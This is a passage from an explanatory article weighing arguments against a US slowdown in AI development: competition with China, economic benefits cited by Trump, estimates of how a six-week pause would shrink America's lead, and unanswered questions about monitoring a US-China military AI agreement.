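Opponents of a slowdown argue that it would let China win the race, because a pause would bind only the American companies that agreed to it. They also argue that American strength keeps the country safe. In November, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Eric Schmidt's national commission on AI concluded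 in 2021 that the United States "must win" the competition.

Trump adds an economic argument. In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He called the technology almost completely good, though he accepted that it needed watching. In his view, a slowdown would sacrifice large benefits and also let China take the lead.

The argument is strongest against a pause by one side, but even then its strength depends on how long the pause lasts and what China does in the meantime. If every American company had matched Anthropic's six-week pause and Chinese progress had continued unchanged, the seven-month lag that Epoch AI estimates would have fallen to about five and a half months. Chinese companies that depend on copying American models would probably slow down too, though perhaps not at once. A six-month pause would be much riskier, since it could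 use up most of the lead.

If the United States and China both joined a slowdown, the lead would stay roughly where it was. Opponents can reply that China might only pretend to join, and Beijing could say the same about Washington. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor even the Shenzhen agreement or said which military operations it covers, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.
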